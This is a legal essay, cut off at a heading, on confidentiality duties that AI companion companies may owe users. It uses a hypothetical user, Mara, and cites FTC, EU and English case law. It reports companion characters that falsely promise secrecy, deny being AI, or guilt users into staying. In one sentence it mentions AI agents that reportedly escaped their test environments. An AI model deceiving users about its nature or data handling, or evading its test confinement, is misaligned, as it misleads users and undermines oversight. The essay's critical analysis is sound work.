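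Suppose Mara's provider trains on chats and lets staff read samples. Someone who has just admitted to drinking again would naturally take "safe" to mean that nobody else will read or use what she wrote. The provider could argue that it meant safe from hackers, but the FTC has long held sellers responsible for a false meaning that reasonable people take from a claim, even if the claim also has a true one. An accurate sentence deep in the privacy policy usually doesn't correct the false impression.

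The promise also has to affect what the user does. The American test seems satisfied, because Mara might have kept quiet about her sister's pregnancy if she had known the policy, and confiding is what people use a companion for. The European test concerns decisions about buying or using a product. The Commission interprets these broadly to include continuing to use a free service, so a promise that keeps Mara talking to the companion could count.

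In Dublin, a national authority could act against the provider, and Mara could also seek compensation herself under rules in force since 2022. In Sacramento, she would have to rely on state law.

Both systems also cover some conduct that involves no false promise. In the United States, as the Federal Reserve explains to banks, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The EU directive prohibits "aggressive" practices. One sign of such a practice is that the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. This rule is close to the confidant's duty not to exploit a secret. If the provider offered Mara an upgrade because she had just said she was drinking, she would have a good argument under it. The provider might reply that it didn't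 know about her drinking because only its software had processed the message.

### Promises in advertising

These tests are easiest to apply to a company's own advertising, because the company chose the words. In 2023 the online therapy service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had promised to keep health information private while sharing it with companies such as Facebook for advertising. A companion company that advertised its conversations as private but shared them in the same way would be in a similar position.

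Companion companies tend to advertise affection. BEUC quotes Replika's slogan, "AI companion who cares", and a claim Character.AI has since dropped, that its characters could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". BEUC argues that attributing human qualities to software may mislead people. That may be so, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a companion doesn't "care" in the sense the advertisement means, and neither slogan promises secrecy.

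In January 2025, three advocacy groups sent the FTC a complaint about Replika that relies partly on claims that are easier to check. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) lists promises of therapeutic benefit with no clinical validation, misstated research and testimonials from users who did not exist. The groups also object to a design they say makes users emotionally dependent. But correcting every advertisement would still leave Luka free to use what Mara told her companion.

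### Promises by the character

The closest real match to "your secret is safe with me" appears in *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, a June 2025 complaint to the FTC and the states from the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups. The complaint concerns "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. When a tester asked one on Character.AI whether private information would stay confidential, it replied that anything the user shared was confidential unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure. A real therapist would mention the same exception, which makes the reply more convincing. But both companies' policies allowed them to use chats for product development and marketing.

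BEUC's testers got a similar answer. Working with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, they invented three users and had each talk to a different product for six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026, in sessions of about half an hour. "Maya", who described domestic violence, talked to a therapist character on Character.AI. It repeatedly told her that their conversations would stay confidential and that it wouldn't notify anyone, even if there were signs of serious harm. "Mark" used Replika, and "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. Because each user tried only one product, the tests can't show whether Replika or My AI would have made Maya the same promise.

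A company could object that it didn't write these sentences, because its model generated them and, on Character.AI, another user had created the character. The Consumer Federation of America has a good answer, which is that creators supply little more than a name, a description and a greeting, and the company's model generates the rest. When the complaint's testers created a trauma therapist character, they specified that it had no licence. It still said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number. It is hard to blame the creators for a falsehood they had tried to prevent.

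The company might do better to argue that the whole conversation is fiction. If Mara and her companion are acting out a detective story and the detective promises to keep her secret, nobody should read the promise as a statement about how her data is stored. The argument is much weaker when a user stops to ask about privacy, as the tester did, because the user then wants a fact about the product and has only the character to ask.

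### Promises in the design

A product can suggest secrecy even when no character or advertisement promises it. Snapchat pins My AI to the top of the user's chat list, among their friends. According to BEUC, Snap promises not to use private messages between users but uses what people write to My AI, including for advertising and to improve the chatbot. The chat window doesn't show this difference. If Mara typed "I'm drinking again" to her sister and then to My AI, the two conversations would look similar but fall under quite different rules.

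Snap has made no false statement here, but the EU directive also covers overall presentation. The FTC took a similar view in its 2016 statement, which explains that advertisements that look like news articles or other independent content can mislead people about what they are reading even if every claim in them is true. A chat with a company that looks like a chat with a friend raises much the same problem.

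The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) has the largest count of such features. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, and found 276 dark patterns, which are design choices likely to manipulate users for the company's benefit. They separately counted 171 features that made the software seem human. Paradot's characters have jobs and a home city, and Linky does not show whether a message comes from a character or a person. Characters often expressed hurt or confusion when a user wanted to leave. Replika has a "diary" that steers users towards particular subjects and encourages them to disclose more.

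Linky's and Nomi's policies allow the companies to use personal data for "any purpose". If a character in either app promised Mara secrecy, there would be a very large gap between that promise and the company's policy.

The figure of 276 counts instances that the researchers identified, not violations of law, and many concern spending rather than secrets. The researchers concede that they can't confirm how much the features manipulate anyone. They treat the presence of a known dark pattern as enough evidence of the designer's intent. That seems too quick, since a designer may copy a feature because other apps have it. Intent matters less under consumer law, where a regulator would mainly need to know what users conclude from the design.

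That is uncertain, because the people Chiu and Foote interviewed had quite different ideas of how private their chats were. A bank with a cheerful cartoon mascot doesn't promise friendship, and a regulator that treated every warm design as a promise of secrecy would soon lose in court. It would have a better case against a specific combination of features, such as a companion that asks for secrets in a window that looks private and never tells users who else can read them.

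Design can also affect when a company asks for money. In BEUC's tests, Replika showed more offers of its paid version when the conversation became emotional or sexual. This may be partly because sexual content and voice messages are paid features, so a user who tries to use them sees an offer. Mara would still see the sales pitch when she was least inclined to think about it.

### What regulators have done

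No regulator seems to have penalised a company because its companion promised to keep a secret. But in September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companions, develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and use or share what people reveal in conversations. It said such chatbots are generally "designed to communicate like a friend or confidant", which may lead people to trust them.

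The orders were for a study, not a prosecution, and focused on children and teenagers. Luka was not among the seven. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings, and no public action seems to have followed the complaint about Replika. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) records that the FTC had earlier referred a complaint about My AI, in January 2025, but that too concerned risks to children, and the FTC gave no details.

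The agency's priorities have changed since then. Under the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, it was to review its investigations and past orders so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the policy statement on chatbots the agency proposed a year later was about political bias.

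On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, though the investigation may have little to do with companions. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* connects the investigation with broader worries about AI safety, including AI agents that escaped their test environments. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts, but notes that the FTC has not named specific conduct.

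American states have been more active. Besides the eight that sued OpenAI in October, several investigated Character.AI after a lawsuit over a child's suicide. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the investigating states identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy before those concerns were resolved. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale of the business, because its assets include private conversations about users' mental health and relationships.

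Unlike a friend who goes bankrupt, a bankrupt AI companion company might have to sell what Mara told its character. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information only if the company had a policy against transferring it. The court must then consider the privacy of the people affected, unless the sale is consistent with the policy. A character's assurance in a chat, such as "safe with me", would probably not count as a policy, so a buyer could end up with the chats even if the character meant it.

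### The duty to disclose that it is AI

Legislators have responded to human-like software mainly by requiring companies to identify it as software. All twelve state companion laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI, according to Tobey and colleagues. New York requires one at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human, and regular reminders for users the company knows are minors. From 2027, Washington will also require companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human. Several other states have that rule only for minors.

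Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design conversational AI systems so that users know, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act did not postpone it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty doesn't apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and a company could argue that calling an app an "AI companion" makes it obvious.

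Some AI companion characters deny being AI when asked. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips published in *The Ticker Tape* the answers that several companion services gave when asked whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time-travelling character answered "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde character replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". A character on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood" and wondered whether the user had been talking to "some sketchy characters". Pi answered that it was an AI.

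Few people would believe that Oscar Wilde was answering them, and BEUC found that Character.AI keeps a small notice below the text box throughout the chat. The Nastia reply is more troubling because it isn't part of any obvious story. These single answers can't show how often characters lie about this, but they do show that a company can display a correct notice while its character contradicts it. Washington's rule addresses that problem directly, whereas a notice alone leaves the user to decide which to believe.

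### Knowing that it is software

Even if every notice works and every character answers truthfully, so that Mara knows her companion is a program, she may still expect it to keep her secret. Like some of Chiu and Foote's participants, she may feel safer confiding in it because it is a program. A notice that the companion is AI doesn't correct a mistake about who keeps the record of what she says, and it could make that mistake worse if she concludes that nobody is listening.

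A different notice could correct the promise of confidentiality. Before Mara first confides anything, the company could tell her, "We keep what you write. Our staff may read it, and we use it to train our models." BEUC similarly wants companies to go beyond "this is an AI" and explain in the interface what a companion cannot do and that it is not a professional. Character.AI's permanent notice, for example, was accurate but did nothing to correct its therapist character's promise of confidentiality.

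There is a good case for stopping there. Mara is an adult, and she may prefer a free companion that learns from her chats to a discreet one that costs £15 a month. BEUC doubts whether someone in distress can consent at all, but a rule based on that doubt would treat millions of users as unable to run their own lives, including those who use a companion for fun. A notice also costs little, and a regulator can check it by opening the app. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls over bans and age checks, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork. Ambrose is writing about children, but the preference for informed choice applies more strongly to adults.

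Informed choice, though, requires the fuller notice. If Mara knows only that the companion is AI, she knows almost nothing about what she is agreeing to. A notice is also as hard to time well as a request for consent. If the company changes its policy six months later, she can refuse the change only by giving up a companion that has learned about her.

Even a perfect notice would leave the company free to use Mara's secret. Once the company has told her plainly that it trains on her chats, it is no longer deceiving her, and an unfairness claim becomes harder because she could have avoided the harm by keeping quiet. Consumer law mostly lets a company choose between keeping a promise and not making one. If Mara asked for secrecy, an honest companion might answer, "I can't promise that." She would be better informed and might reasonably tell a friend instead. But if the companion kept inviting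 her to confide, the company would still be encouraging her to trust it with secrets it had just declined to protect. Whether this could create a stronger legal duty depends on law outside the deception tests.

The EU may add to those tests with a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission opened a public consultation in July 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the Act is unlikely to bind anyone for some years. BEUC wants the Act to ban AI that poses as a therapist and manipulative features in companions. It also wants the EU to consider making companies prove that they did not manipulate a user. None of these measures would require a companion company to keep a user's secrets. The closest is a ban on exploitative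 personalisation, which could stop the company from using Mara's drinking to decide when to offer her an upgrade.

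## Legal grounds for holding the company to a confidant's duties

A company that never promises secrecy may not deceive anyone when it uses what Mara told it. To hold it to a confidant's duties, she would need a law that imposes them even without a promise. She might rely on breach of confidence, a fiduciary duty or a duty of care.

### Friends as strangers in law

The company presents its product as a friend, but that doesn't help Mara much, because courts seldom hold friends liable for disloyalty. American courts treat some relationships as fiduciary by their nature, including those between lawyer and client and between doctor and patient, but friendship isn't one of them. Leib's *Friends as Fiduciaries* collects cases in which judges explain why. In 1881 a Connecticut court ruled that "friendship is unknown to law or equity" in the case of a woman who had sold property to a man she trusted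 as a friend. In 1936 a California court rejected a similar claim between two doctors who had been close for years, because each was "self-sufficient, competent, and independent".

Other courts have been more generous, recognising informal fiduciary relationships in which one person trusts another who has influence over them. Friendship can be evidence of such a relationship. A California appeal court in 1972 had "no difficulty" finding one in a long and intimate friendship, but it gave the person whose confidence had been broken only modest remedies. Most courts require more than friendship, usually proof that one friend dominated the other.

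Leib wants courts to be more willing to treat close friends as fiduciaries. In his main example, John and David have talked for years about starting an environmentally friendly drinks company. David sells the idea to an acquaintance and gets a million-dollar contract. John has no contract with David and never called the idea secret, but he feels betrayed, and Leib thinks fiduciary law describes the betrayal well. Posner, in *Huck and Jim and Law*, predicts that many readers will object that anyone who wants the law to regulate friendship doesn't understand friendship. Leib also considers the worry that legal duties would crowd out trust. Mara would lose some of that trust if a friend kept her secret only for fear of a lawsuit.

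Mara loses nothing if a company keeps her secret for that reason. The California court's reason for refusing the doctor's claim doesn't apply to the company either, because she and the company are not independent equals. The company wrote the terms, holds the records and can change the companion overnight. Calling the product a friend doesn't make its maker a fiduciary, but the arguments against suing friends are mostly weaker when the defendant is a business.

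### Breach of confidence

English law can bind a friend without calling the friend a fiduciary. The usual starting point is the Chancery Division's *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), a case about a moped. Coco had designed an engine and spent months discussing it with a company that was interested in making it. They never signed a contract. The company broke off the talks and then brought out its own moped, with a piston of Coco's design. Mr Justice Megarry held that a claim without a contract normally needs three elements:

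1. The information has "the necessary quality of confidence", so it is not already public knowledge.
2. The recipient got it in circumstances that create an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who shared it.

Megarry's test for the second element was whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence, even if nobody said so. He imagined a bystander asking Coco and the company at the outset whether they should agree that everything was confidential, and thought they would have answered testily, "But it obviously is". Mara would have said the same about her sister's pregnancy. Megarry also doubted that courts should protect "trivial tittle-tattle", however confidential, so most of what people tell a companion about their day is probably not covered.

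*Stephens v Avery* (1988) applied these ideas to friends. A woman told a friend about her sexual relationship with another woman, and a newspaper published the details. The judge let her claim go ahead. According to Pawlowski's *Privacy law*, he held that it was unconscionable for the recipient to reveal such information, whether the duty of confidence was express or arose from the relationship. The Court of Appeal also protected a friend's confidences in *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006). Niema Ash had written a book about her former friend, the folk singer Loreena McKennitt. The trial judge refused to protect passages he considered "anodyne", but he barred others, including details of McKennitt's health and her grief for her fiancé, and the appeal failed. It counted against Ash that she had written that McKennitt "confided to me" some of what she then revealed.

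A companion company's own conduct may provide similar evidence against it. If its advertising offers a confidant and its software asks users what is troubling them, the company should expect them to answer in confidence.

Suppose Mara lives in Dublin, where the courts apply much the same test as in England. Her drinking is private and serious enough to meet the first element. On the second, the company might argue that only software received her message. But it designed the software to receive such messages, and a court can ask what a reasonable company would have realised. The privacy policy is a bigger obstacle, as it was for Heppner's claim of privilege. An Irish judge would have to weigh a clause Mara probably never read against a character that encouraged her to talk. No court seems to have decided such a case against a companion company.

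The third element is useful to Mara because it covers use as well as disclosure. Coco's complaint was that the company had taken information he gave it for a joint project and used it for its own product. Training a model on Mara's confession, or using it to choose advertisements, looks much the same if she didn't authorise it. Megarry suspected that in business the duty might only be not to use the information without paying, but Mara isn't seeking payment for what she confessed about her drinking. He also suggested that a stricter duty might apply outside commerce, and mentioned the Duchess of Argyll, who had stopped her former husband from publishing the secrets of their marriage.

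The claim would be doubtful if the companion merely asked her whether she had had a drink. The company would have used her information in a way she had forbidden, and the question might upset her badly. But the leading cases concern people who told outsiders or profited from what they knew, and a judge might be reluctant to find a breach when nobody heard the secret except the person who had confided it.

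Mara's sister might have her own claim over the pregnancy. The In-House Lawyer's *Whose confidential information is it anyway?* describes a further requirement that the claimant be the person entitled to the confidence, which the sister surely is. She never dealt with the company, but the Court of Appeal explained that people can owe a duty without any prior relationship if they should know that the information is private. Mara might also be able to sue. Megarry left open whether claimants must always suffer harm themselves, and gave the example of a secret that would gravely injure a claimant's relation or friend.

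The duty also has an exception for emergencies. English courts allow disclosure when the public interest in it outweighs the interest in secrecy, and in 1990 they used this exception to protect a psychiatrist who had warned the authorities about a dangerous patient. That case concerned danger to others, so a company that rang Mara's sister after Mara's last message would need to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to danger to Mara herself.

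### The narrower American claim

Mara's position is worse in Sacramento. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove explains that the American claim for breach of confidentiality grew out of fiduciary relationships. Its classic cases involve doctors who revealed what patients had told them. A court that followed those cases closely would first ask whether the company was like a doctor, whereas an English court could start by asking what a reasonable recipient would have understood.

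The better-known American privacy claim, for publicising private facts, requires that the defendant spread the information widely. A company that sent Mara's messages to one advertising firm would probably not be liable, nor would one that only trained its models on them. Mara could also try suing under California's constitution, because its right to privacy binds businesses as well as the state. But she would have to show that she reasonably expected privacy and that the invasion was serious, so the company would point to its policy again.

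If the character told her "your secret is safe with me", she could also try promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce some promises that people have relied on. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not stop a political source from making this claim against newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret. But the reporters had authority to speak for their papers, and the company would deny that its character had authority to speak for it.

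American law has one advantage if Mara can establish a confidential relationship with the company. Solove describes a 1965 case in which a court held an insurer liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence. By the same reasoning, an advertiser that knowingly persuaded the company to hand over Mara's secrets might also be liable.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary must keep secrets, but the central duty is loyalty, which means a fiduciary may not profit from the relationship at the other person's expense without their informed consent. This matches the confidant's duty not to use a secret for one's own ends, a duty that neither data-protection law nor consumer law fully imposes.

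The idea of applying fiduciary law to technology companies is older than chatbots. TeachPrivacy credits Ian Kerr with proposing it for internet providers in 2001. Solove extended it to companies that collect personal data in 2004, and Jack Balkin popularized it in 2016 under the name "information fiduciaries". Balkin argued that such companies have special power over the people whose data they hold, and so have special duties not to harm them. He also chose this model because the First Amendment makes it hard to stop American companies from using or passing on information, but leaves more room to regulate those with fiduciary duties, as it does with doctors and lawyers.

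In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. The directors of a typical American technology company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes more money when users stay longer and reveal more, serving users faithfully means earning less. Khan and Pozen thought that a duty strong enough to resolve this conflict would require a different business model, and that a weaker duty would mostly make the companies look trustworthy.

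Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law imposed duties towards users, obeying them would be no more disloyal to shareholders than paying the minimum wage. Fund managers listed on the stock market already owe duties both to their shareholders and to the people whose money they invest. I think this answers the legal objection but not the practical one. A company can have a duty to leave Mara's secret alone and still have a strong incentive to look for ways round it. That incentive may be weaker for a company that sells subscriptions than for one that sells advertising, although users who become dependent also stay subscribed for longer.

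### Marks's case for companions

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) gives a different explanation of why Balkin's proposal never took hold in law. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by the person it protects, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Marks argues that digital platforms lack all three, but that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists, agents and companions cultivate them.

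The first premise is easy to accept where trust is concerned. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) quotes the opening words of Replika's website, which include "Always on your side". That is close to a layman's definition of loyalty. But the premise seems weaker on purpose and delegation. A client hires a lawyer to win a case and lets the lawyer make decisions about it. Mara talks about her rent and a television series, and has delegated nothing to the company except, perhaps, keeping her secrets. That may be enough to support a duty of confidentiality. A court would have much less basis for deciding whether the company was disloyal in some wider sense, because it had no other task to carry out for her.

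Marks's second premise is that an AI system can create the duty through its own speech, which no earlier product could do. If the character keeps telling Mara that she can trust it with anything, the duty may arise even if the company's advertising was modest. The company would reply that people become fiduciaries by undertaking to act for someone, and that it undertook nothing and cannot predict every sentence its model writes. A user could coax a character into swearing loyalty and then sue. Marks partly answers this by placing systems on a spectrum, from products marketed for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill to products onto which users project an authority that the system never claimed. Courts would consider the marketing, the design, what the system said and how people actually relied on it. One coaxed sentence would then carry little weight, but the company would find it hard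 to dismiss an assurance that the character gave unprompted to thousands of users.

The third premise makes the deployer responsible, meaning the company that gave a vulnerable user access to the system. Its duties cover only what the system undertook to do, so a company whose character plays a doctor doesn't acquire all of a doctor's obligations. This fits the division in which the character shapes Mara's expectations and the company has to meet them. Khan and Pozen's objection also applies here, since the deployer has shareholders. It may also be unclear who the deployer is when one company rents its model from another and a user wrote the character. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes treating both the company that trained the model and the company that operates the product as fiduciaries, which would make it harder for each to blame the other. But that proposal concerns AI agents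 that carry out tasks for users, and it limits the duty to the task.

Finally, Marks argues that companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms, because inviting a fiduciary's level of trust while refusing the responsibility is the kind of opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent. Yet fiduciary law lets people give up some of its protection. A client can accept a lawyer's conflict of interest once the lawyer has explained it properly. A plain warning might also prevent the duty from arising. If the companion had told Mara on the first evening that the company trained on her chats, she would struggle to show that she trusted it not to. Marks's premise is convincing against a clause on page nine of the terms, which is where he directs it, but not against a warning that users see and understand.

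If all four premises hold, the company owes Mara three duties. Loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, so the company could not take a clinic's money for steering her there or time an upgrade offer for the night she was drinking. Confidentiality would forbid unauthorised monetisation of what she confides, as well as its disclosure. Care would require the competence the system was built to have. Marks thinks courts can start recognising these duties now, without new legislation, because they have always recognised new fiduciary relationships case by case. Mara would then not have to wait for her legislature, but somebody would have to bring the first case and risk losing it.

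### Loyalty as a design principle

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a conversational agent designed to behave like a trusted adviser should meet an adviser's standards. He calls this "fiduciary design". The agent would disclose conflicts of interest, for instance in a line at the top of a message. It would not prolong conversations at the expense of the user's mental health. The company would share information with third parties only with the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. The agent could ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation and explain what the user would lose by choosing more privacy. Some users might want their chats to disappear after a while, as they can on Signal.

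Erickson considers three objections. One is that a tool can no more owe loyalty than a hammer can. He replies that the company can owe the duty instead, and that a product that builds a relationship with a person and gives advice about every part of their life is unlike a hammer anyway. His reply seems right, though this objection is the easiest of the three to answer.

Others may object that the scheme is unworkable or would harm the industry. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, and that technology companies can afford to comply. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because a law firm's clients pay it for loyal advice, while many AI users pay nothing.

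The last objection is that a loyal agent could become overbearing and refuse, say, to recommend a vape. Erickson wants it to warn and inform as an adviser would, and to refuse only egregious requests, but he concedes that the line will be hard to draw. Mara's case shows the difficulty, because a companion that had to serve her best interests might conclude that someone who is drinking again ought to talk about it, and raise the one subject she had put off limits. A doctor might well do that, but a confidant who had agreed not to would be breaking a promise. A duty to act in Mara's interests would therefore need to give way to the terms she set, at least outside an emergency.

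His suggestion about privacy preferences comes closer than most proposals to letting users settle terms with a confidant. But users probably wouldn't want to go through a consent form every evening. It would be more natural to ask once and offer to change the answers whenever the user sets a new condition, as Mara did.

### A duty of care

Negligence law already imposes a duty of care on companies, which requires them to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. But courts are wary of claims for distress alone. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, notes that the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI will consider only physical harm. If the company exposed Mara's secrets, she would suffer shame and perhaps a rift with her sister, neither of which is physical.

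In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) propose a wider duty for companion providers to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They compare the rules in Australia, California and New York with OpenAI's own safety measures, and prefer the Australian code, which requires companies to assess risks, handle complaints and report to a regulator every year. But even that code deals with a list of particular dangers, mostly harmful content. Fraser and colleagues think the underlying problem is the power a company gains by controlling an intimate relationship, and that anyone who benefits from other people's reliance should owe those people something in return.

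They deliberately leave the duty open-ended and expect companies to resist it for that reason. Britain set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms but, by their account, ended up with fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. To avoid this, they would have regulators and companies develop guidance together, but following the guidance would not by itself prove that a company had done enough. Courts could use familiar ideas such as reasonableness to limit the duty.

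The companies' complaint deserves more weight than it gets here. An engineer deciding how the software should treat Mara's request about the drinking needs to know what the law requires before the companion replies, and she can't work that out from "show real care". Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that they have only sketched the duty.

A duty of care can also work against confidentiality. If the company may be liable when Mara comes to harm, it has a reason to scan more of her messages, let more staff read them and ring her sister sooner. A human friend also has to weigh caring for someone against keeping quiet, but without the worry about damages, which would give a company a reason to disclose even when Mara's safety didn't require it. A statute could reduce this incentive by treating unnecessary disclosure as a failure of care too.

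### Lessons from family law

Huntington looks to family law for guidance because it has long dealt with attachment and the vulnerability that comes with it. Family law shows that leaving a relationship unregulated is not neutral. When the law treated violence between spouses as a private matter, it left power with the violent spouse, and she argues that leaving AI companions unregulated likewise leaves power with the companies.

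Huntington admits that family law doesn't cover friendship, and a companion is more like a friend than a spouse. She answers that she is borrowing family law's principles, not claiming that a companion is a relative. Family law has also changed as relationships have. Protection against domestic violence once covered only spouses and now extends to people who live together or are dating.

Huntington's most useful distinction is between a relative who listens to someone's troubles, whom the state doesn't regulate, and a person who offers therapy to the public for a fee, whom it does. She uses it to argue for standards that therapy bots must meet before companies market them. The reasoning seems to extend further than she takes it, because a company that charges a monthly fee for friendship is also selling to the public what a relative gives for free. Companions wouldn't necessarily need a licence,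 but the company can't claim the freedom from regulation that friends have, because that freedom belongs to people who aren't in business.

Another lesson is less helpful to Mara. Family law protects children more strictly than adults, whose autonomy it respects. Huntington thinks lighter measures, such as warning labels, may be appropriate for adults. She wants stronger privacy protection for what people tell companions, but her strictest proposals are for minors.

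### What the terms of service accept

Companies' contracts mostly give little support for any of these duties. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) finds that commercial AI providers generally do not agree to act as fiduciaries for consumers. Some business terms expressly deny that the provider is the customer's agent. Consumer terms more often have a similar effect indirectly, by warning users not to rely on the product for professional advice, offering it "as is", making users responsible for how they use it, and capping the company's liability to them. The terms also leave users with much of the risk to confidentiality.

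These are the terms of general AI services, but Luka's policy for Replika also shifts responsibility to users, for example by leaving Mara to notify her sister. Luka does accept part of a confidant's duty by promising not to use conversations for marketing. If that promise is part of Mara's contract, she may be able to enforce it without proving that Luka is a fiduciary.

Companies will accept more duties when customers insist. Loyal Agents, the Stanford initiative behind Greenwood's work, notes that providers of legal software often agree to act as the customer's agent in a limited role and to keep information confidential, so that lawyers can use the software without endangering privilege. The technology evidently doesn't prevent such promises, but Mara has less bargaining power than a law firm.

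A disclaimer doesn't always work, either. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. California doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Either rule could remove a clause the company was relying on, though neither makes the company a confidant. An American company may still be able to keep Mara out of court by requiring private arbitration, which would also prevent her case from setting a precedent.

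### What Mara could win

| Ground | Duties it would secure | Who could sue | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidence in England or Ireland | Not passing the secret on; not using it for the company's own ends; perhaps not raising it | Mara, and her sister over the pregnancy | The information was private and serious, the company should have known it was confidential, and it used it without authority, probably causing harm |
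| Breach of confidentiality in the US | Mainly not passing it on | Mara, if a court extends the claim to companion companies | A relationship of trust comparable to a patient's with a doctor, and a disclosure she did not authorise |
| Fiduciary duty, as Marks proposes | Not passing it on; not using it for the company's own ends; some of the duty to settle terms, through informed consent | Mara, but probably not her sister, who placed no trust in the company | The product invited her trust, she reasonably relied on it, and the company disclosed or profited from her secret without informed consent |
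| Duty of care, as Fraser and colleagues propose | Any of the five, but only where breaking it would cause foreseeable harm | A regulator, Mara or both, depending on the statute | Foreseeable harm, a failure to take reasonable steps, and a link between the two |

Fiduciary law has the most suitable remedy for exploitation. A court can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over the profit, so Mara would not have to prove a loss. But the profit from training on one person's chats may be a fraction of a penny, so the remedy would matter to a company only if thousands of users sued together.

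Lawsuits do least for the duty of repair. A judge can award damages but can't make the company trustworthy again, and Mara may not want to keep talking to a company she has just taken to court. An injunction might help her more. If an Irish judge accepted that bringing up the drinking was a misuse of her confidence, the judge could order the company to stop, which would give legal force to the one term she set.

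To get that order, she would have to tell a court about the drinking, but this needn't make it public. In McKennitt's case, the trial judge heard the claim in private and described the protected passages only in a confidential appendix to his judgment. Keeping the case from Mara's sister would be harder, especially if the claim included the pregnancy.

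## Writing the duties as rules that can be checked

An injunction would apply to one company's treatment of one user, and few users would want to bring the lawsuit needed to get it. A rule for every provider would spare Mara the lawsuit, but only if somebody could check whether companies obeyed it. To make that possible, the rule would have to define a confidant's duties more precisely than friends have ever had to.

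The table drafts each of the five duties as a rule. The drafts are illustrations, and no legislature has considered them.

| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger | What the rule requires | Exceptions | Proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to pass information on | The provider, and any company that runs its model | A user writes something that the provider stores | Disclose no message or memory note to outsiders | Separate consent from the person the information is about; contractors under the same duty; legal orders; emergencies, under a protocol the user has seen | A list of recipients, access logs and an inspection of where data goes | A fixed sum per disclosure; deletion by the recipient |
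| Not to use it for one's own ends | The same companies | The same | Use messages only to reply to the user and keep the service safe; never exploit distress or dependence | Training on passages the user has agreed to share | Inspection of data flows; matched test accounts | Surrender of the profit; removal from training data |
| To reveal and raise only what was agreed | The provider | A user asks the chatbot not to raise a subject | Keep the request as long as the information; neither mention the subject nor hint at it | The user raises it or lifts the ban; danger to life | Test conversations before launch and after each major update | Prompt correction; a fixed sum if the fault recurs after a complaint |
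| To settle and revise the terms | The provider | A companion first invites personal conversation; a user sets a term; the provider changes its policy | Explain the terms, confirm new ones and admit at once if the product cannot keep them | Terms that would break the law or endanger someone | Records of requests and replies; tests of what users understood | The old terms continue for old messages; the user can leave with a copy and a refund |
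| To repair a breach | The provider | The provider learns that it broke another rule | Within 72 hours, tell the user what happened, who learned what and what has changed; offer new terms | Delay if notice would endanger someone | Dated incident records; a repeat test of the fault | A fixed sum for concealing a breach |

Under the draft on disclosure, Mara could let the company share what she said about her drinking but not her sister's pregnancy.

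### Where a precise rule works

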